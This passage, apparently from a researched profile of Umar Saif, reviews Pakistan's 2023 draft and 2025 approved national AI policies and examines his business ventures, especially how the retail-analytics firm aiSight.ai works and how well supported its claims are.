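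Saif was the minister for telecommunication, but the interior minister, Gohar Ejaz, gave the public warning. Two days before the vote, Ejaz said the government might suspend the internet in areas with security problems, according to Dawn's *Govt hints at shutting down internet over ‘security’ issue* (2024). As a member of the cabinet, Saif shared responsibility for the decision, but it is unclear whether he supported it.

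### The AI policy he inherited

Saif's predecessor, Syed Aminul Haque, announced the draft of Pakistan's first national AI policy on 24 May 2023 and invited comments until 15 June, according to the Press Information Department's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Need of Hour* (2023). Work on the draft began earlier, since the acknowledgments in the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* date it to 2022. They also thank two firms, RSM Pakistan and GlowBug Technologies.

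In September 2023 Saif told Arab News that he aimed to finalise the policy and bring it into force by December. The ministry's spokesman described the same four pillars that Haque had published in May, so the newspaper's statement that "his team" had prepared the draft is true only in the sense that the ministry's staff now worked for him.

One pillar of the AI policy, awareness and readiness, covered public campaigns, school curricula and training. Another, market enablement, covered funding, computing power and research centres. The third, a "progressive and trusted environment", dealt with regulation, including sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Under the transformation and evolution pillar, IT boards would draw up plans for industries and government departments to adopt AI.

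A National AI Fund would pay for much of this. It would permanently receive at least 30% of the money in Ignite, the government's technology research fund, and have its own board and a chief executive from industry. The fund would finance centres of excellence in Islamabad, Karachi and Lahore, with smaller ones elsewhere. The ministry gave these centres a wide range of work, from training and research grants to school curricula and the standardisation of government data.

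The ministry also proposed an AI regulatory directorate. It would oversee automated processing of personal data, write guidelines on disinformation from generative AI, and run the sandboxes. But the directorate was to be part of a National Commission for Personal Data Protection, which did not yet exist because parliament had not passed the law to create it.

The ministry acknowledged that AI could displace workers and proposed to retrain them. It planned 200,000 training places a year for five years and 20,000 paid internships a year. Saif also told Arab News in September that people needed training in AI skills because these "can be quite valuable". But the draft's main target was to train one million IT graduates by 2027, which would do little for people who lost jobs in other fields. Haque had spoken of only 100,000 graduates in five years.

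The lawyer Sahar Iqbal (2023), in *Pakistan’s Draft National AI Policy*, called the draft commendable, though she wanted it to deal with political bias in AI systems. A writer in The Friday Times was much harsher, calling it "mostly fanciful". The writer objected to new layers of bureaucracy and thought that the lack of a data protection law would deter investors. The ministry wanted 50 municipalities to use AI by 2030, but the writer doubted that Pakistan had that many with enough IT to do so.

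The ministry had put its numbers together loosely. For example, it wanted 2,000 AI patent filings by 2026 but planned to support only 400 a year, so reaching the target would take five years.

*Decoding Pakistan’s National AI Policy 2023* (2023), by the Islamabad think tank IPRI, criticised the draft for its thin treatment of ethics, scarce resources and lack of measurable goals. The last criticism is odd, because the draft has 15 numbered targets, all with deadlines; the problem was whether anyone could meet them. *Policy Shortfalls* (Jahangir, 2023) argued that the ministry had neglected the private sector and relied on public development money. This is only partly fair, since the ministry wanted to run the centres of excellence as public-private partnerships.

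Saif's December deadline passed. In August 2024, The Friday Times' *Pakistan's AI Aspirations* complained of an "uncomfortable silence" since the consultation. The policy was still a draft the following January, according to Business Recorder's *MoITT yet to finalise AI policy* (2025). The cabinet approved it only in July 2025, when Khawaja was minister.

Saif played a small part in the AI policy. He inherited a draft, continued the consultation and left before the ministry had finished it. His most lasting contribution may be the expert committee the ministry was forming in September 2023, if it is the same one that completed the text. Haque had already promised such a committee in May. To his credit, Saif does not include the policy in the long list of federal achievements on his website.

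### What changed by 2025

Some earlier critics joined the committee. The Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) names Aneel Salman as the committee's chair. He held the economic security post at IPRI from which the 2023 critique had come. Amir Jahangir was a member.

The approved policy has six pillars instead of four, with infrastructure and international partnerships now separate pillars. Its safeguards are also more specific, and include a public register of the government's AI systems, human oversight in high-risk uses, impact assessments, and outside audits with redress for people harmed by a decision. These safeguards partly answer the complaint about ethics.

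The approved policy keeps much of the 2023 plan. The AI fund still gets at least 30% of Ignite's research money, though a committee replaces the independent board and chief executive. A new AI Council, which the IT minister chairs, oversees the whole policy. The AI directorate is still supposed to be part of the data protection commission, but its deadline has moved from 2024 to 2026. The data protection law was still a draft when the cabinet approved the policy.

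Two years later, the ministry still wants a million people trained by 2027. But it plans to train 200,000 a year, which would take until 2030 if it started in 2025. The patent target for 2026 is now 2,000 in one column of a table and 1,000 in the next.

The 2023 passage on job displacement no longer appears. *MoITT to build apps for ministries* (Bhutta, 2025) reports that cabinet members raised the subject themselves. They acknowledged that people could lose their jobs to AI, stressed the need to retrain those at risk, and told the ministry to concentrate on commercial applications instead of building AI platforms.

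Islam (2025), in *Will AI Transform Pakistan?*, welcomed the policy but found gaps in funding, infrastructure and regulation, much as critics had two years earlier. The Digital Rights Foundation said in *DRF Analyses Pakistans National AI Policy 2025* (2026) that its analysis of the 2023 draft was still relevant to the version the cabinet had approved.

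## What has he done in business and said about AI since 2018?

Saif joined the Jang media group as chief digital officer in January 2019, within three months of losing his Punjab posts. In February he founded SurveyAuto, now called aiSight.ai, and announced an investment firm, Khudi Ventures.

### Jang and Khudi Ventures

Jang publishes the Urdu daily Jang and The News International, and owns the television channel Geo News. Saif calls the company Pakistan's largest media conglomerate and says his job was to transform it digitally, but he gives no audience or revenue figures to show what changed.

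He has probably left the job. The biography on his website describes it in the past tense, and The Org, a directory of company staff, lists it among his previous roles. His home page still describes it in the present tense, but that page is partly out of date, since its heading uses aiSight.ai's old name, SurveyAuto.

Saif also hosted "Geo tu Aisay", a Geo News show in which Pakistanis told their life stories in TED-style talks. He says it was one of the country's most watched programmes whenever it was running. Before the show, he had edited the Pakistani edition of MIT Technology Review, the magazine that gave him his TR35 award, from 2014 to 2018, and had appeared on "Idea Croron Ka", a television contest for entrepreneurs.

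Khudi Ventures is a venture studio, a firm that starts companies itself instead of only investing in other people's. Saif says it replicates successful consumer internet products for Pakistan, and he lists niche social networks, online advertising, digital payments and e-commerce. This work is less original than BitMate or Polly, though copying a proven product removes some of the risk. He calls Khudi the country's largest venture studio but doesn't say how many companies it has started or how much it has invested.

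Saif is also chief executive of Dil Ka Rishta, a matchmaking app he launched in 2022. The Org's profile calls it "Pakistan's largest social app", which cannot be literally true because tens of millions of people in Pakistan use Facebook and WhatsApp. It may well be the largest Pakistani app for finding a spouse, but the profile gives no user numbers.

### From health planning to corner shops

Saif started SurveyAuto to work on health care in developing countries, according to Forbes' *How aiSight Helped The World's Biggest Consumer Companies Find Their Way* (2022). Planners there often do not know how many people live in an area or what treatment they are getting. If vaccinators reach 800 children in a district, for example, officials cannot tell without a count whether that is nearly all of the children or only half. Saif's solution was to estimate the population from satellite images. He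 hoped detailed maps of where people lived would also make it possible to predict where a disease would spread.

The Gates Foundation funded the company in 2019, according to International Finance's *Start-up of the Week*. Bill Gates had praised Saif's work on immunisation in Punjab the year before.

Forbes reports that officials in Pakistan used the system to intervene in outbreaks with "hugely positive results", but names no outbreak and gives no figures. The dengue studies from Saif's years at PITB are not evidence for this claim, because they relied on helpline calls and field workers' reports rather than satellite maps.

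Makers of consumer packaged goods (CPGs), such as food, drinks, soap and cigarettes, have a similar problem. Saif described it in *Why CPGs Struggle to Grow in Emerging Markets* (2021), an article for the trade magazine Consumer Goods Technology. In rich countries, a manufacturer can do well with a strong brand and enough shelf space in the big chains. But in emerging markets, most sales take place in hundreds of thousands of small shops that have no scanner at the till, so there is no direct record of what each shop has sold or has in stock. Saif calls these places "dark markets".

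The usual remedy is a retail audit, in which researchers visit shops, count the stock and report each brand's share of the market, typically once a month. Saif told Forbes that this information was often patchy and out of date, and that many companies had pulled out of promising countries because they could not see what was happening there.

By September 2022 aiSight.ai's clients included Unilever, PepsiCo, Red Bull, Reckitt, British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International, according to News Direct's *Data analytics start up aiSight.ai launches in Africa with FMCG giants* (2022), a company press release. ("FMCG" stands for "fast-moving consumer goods" and means much the same as "CPG".) Clients pay a subscription based on the products and countries they want to follow.

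### How aiSight.ai works

The first stage is a map of potential customers. Software identifies built-up areas in satellite images, and the company combines these with data on living standards to estimate each neighbourhood's population and social class. According to G2's *About Aisight*, a product listing, the maps divide the world into 100-metre squares. International Finance mentions three other sources: phone call records, the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, and hyperspectral images, which record many more bands of light than an ordinary photograph.

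The company supplements a map of homes with data on how consumers move around and on footfall, the number of people who visit a place, because a kiosk beside a bus station may sell mainly to people who live elsewhere. In its announcements, the company does not explain where it gets these data or how it protects the privacy of the people in them.

In the second stage, aiSight.ai estimates what each shop sells. Manufacturers normally sell to distributors, who sell to shops, and many distributors keep their records on software that aiSight.ai can read. Machine-learning models use these records of deliveries to shops, called "secondary sales", to estimate each shop's sales to customers, which nobody has recorded.

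What shops order can differ a lot from what customers buy. A shopkeeper who expects a price rise might buy ten cartons of soap in one week and take two months to sell them. The distributor's records would show a jump in sales even though customers were buying no more soap than before. A model has to smooth out such jumps but not real changes in demand. Saif wrote that the company builds "millions" of models to forecast demand for each shop, type of shop, kind of consumer and sales territory.

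In the last stage, the software compares its estimates with what the client is doing. Suppose 20 of the 100 shops in a neighbourhood stock a company's shampoo, but half the shops do in other neighbourhoods with similar residents. The software would report about 30 shops as missed opportunities. It can also look for badly chosen product ranges and shops likely to run out of stock. For a sales promotion, it tries to estimate how much the company would have sold without it, so the client can see whether the promotion paid for itself.

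The client's field staff receive the results as a daily list of tasks on their phones. In an example from ProPakistani's *Pakistani AI Startup Becomes NielsenIQ’s Global Partner* (2024), when more shops run out of a product, the teams responsible for those places get instructions to speed up deliveries.

Much of this resembles the system Punjab's health inspectors used. One of the company's two main products, AiQ RTM, sends questionnaires to field workers' phones and lets managers follow the workers' movements and performance on a live dashboard. Another tool contacts customers by text message and automated call, as the Citizen Feedback Monitoring Program did. The 2022 press release's claim that the technology "eliminates the cost and delay of manual data collection" was exaggerated. The company still sells software for collecting data by hand, presumably because satellite images and delivery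 records leave gaps that only a visit can fill.

### How accurate is it?

Forbes writes that aiSight.ai can predict "with great accuracy" how many people live and work in a place. But that article, Saif's own account of the method and the company's press releases give no error rate and describe no test.

Such a test would not be hard to design. The company could hire people to count stock and sales in a few hundred shops, withhold the results from its models, and then compare them with the models' estimates. It could check its population maps against a recent census in the same way. The maps are worth checking because satellite images don't show how many people live in a building. Of three buildings the same size, one may house a single family, another may house five, and the third may be a warehouse.

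International Finance reports the company's claim that clients of its other main product, AiQ RGM, gain an average of 3% in market share and 12% in "presence". The market-share figure is ambiguous. For a brand with 20% of the market, it could mean a rise to 20.6% or to 23%. There is also no comparison with similar brands that did not use the software. Some clients are direct rivals, such as British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, which could both gain share in the same country only at the expense of other companies.

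The best evidence that aiSight.ai is useful comes from a customer, Reckitt. In the 2022 press release, Akbar Shah, Reckitt's general manager for West and East Africa, said that the company had seen "phenomenal growth" with the product and planned to introduce it in several more countries that year. Even in a press release, a large company's decision to expand its use of a product is some evidence that it finds the product useful. But Shah gave no figures, and Reckitt might have grown for other reasons.

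Jason Elliot, a retail analytics consultant, called such a platform the industry's "Holy Grail" in both the press release and the Forbes article, which came out on the same day. Both use identical wording for his remark and for a long quotation from Saif, so the article adds little weight to Elliot's praise and does not independently confirm the company's account.

### NielsenIQ and Saudi Arabia

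In 2022 aiSight.ai presented itself as a replacement for the "decades old" methods of retail auditors like Nielsen. In May 2024, about two months after Saif left the caretaker cabinet, it joined the partner network of NielsenIQ, the successor to Nielsen's retail business. The partnership gives aiSight.ai access to NielsenIQ's retail sales data for clients the two companies share. Saif said these clients could act on NielsenIQ's monthly market-share figures, and that his company could set up its platform for them in a few weeks.

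This was a change of tone from his 2021 article, in which he had written that the previous month's market share was "not actionable". The two positions can be reconciled, because each kind of data supplies something the other lacks. A client's delivery records cover its own products shop by shop, but usually contain nothing about its competitors. An audit covers the competitors, but in too little detail to show which shops are the problem. ProPakistani quotes the company as saying that it combines the two to find the routes, shops and products that are doing badly. Even so, the partnership suggests that aiSight.ai had not made the traditional audit unnecessary.

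On 15 April 2026 the company announced its own monthly retail audit for Saudi Arabia, which tracks more than 630,000 outlets, according to Arab News' *Pakistani technologist-linked AI firm launches Saudi tracking system covering 630,000 outlets* (2026). The company's 2022 press release had already listed Saudi Arabia, along with Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya, as a country where clients used its platform.

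The 630,000 figure comes from the company. It amounts to one outlet for every 56 of Saudi Arabia's about 35 million people, which suggests that the company is counting much more than grocery shops. "Tracks" is also vague. The audit combines satellite images, consumer movement and footfall with sales data from individual outlets, but the company did not say how many of the 630,000 supply sales data. A model presumably estimates sales for the rest.

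aiSight.ai estimates the revenue opportunity in Saudi retail audits at about $15 million. If that figure is annual, it is about $24 a year for each outlet, or $2 a month. That is too little to pay a person to visit every shop each month, so an audit on this scale only makes sense if software does most of the work. The Saudi market is also small compared with the $30 billion global industry the company spoke of in 2022. The company plans to invest "several million dollars" in Saudi Arabia over the next few years and wants to become the dominant provider.

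### His statements on AI

As a businessman, Saif has talked about AI mainly as a tool for selling consumer goods. His most interesting argument, made in the 2021 article, is that poorer markets need more sophisticated technology than rich ones. Manufacturers can get sales data from shop scanners in rich countries, but in Pakistan or Nigeria they have to infer sales from indirect evidence, which is harder. He thought that AI for such markets had received too little attention and would become more important as shops reopened after the Covid-19 pandemic. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, and it fits the research on users with poor connectivity that he had been doing since 2005.

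In September 2022 he described aiSight.ai as an "entirely automated command and control centre" that monitors every shop and product and sends an alert when it finds a chance to sell more. At the Saudi launch in April 2026, he similarly said that brands in fast-changing markets needed "continuous intelligence and daily decision support" instead of static reports. In both cases people act on the software's recommendations, but they have less to decide than before.

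Searches in English and Urdu found no column, talk or interview from 2024 to 2026 in which Saif discusses local AI models, regulation, the risks of advanced AI, or AI's effect on jobs or software exports.

His website describes him as an adviser to the United Nations Development Programme in Pakistan. In February 2024, while he was still a minister, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, appointed him to its Digital Innovation Board. The board is part of the union's Innovation and Entrepreneurship Alliance for Digital Development and, as that name indicates, deals with technology and start-ups in general, not AI in particular.
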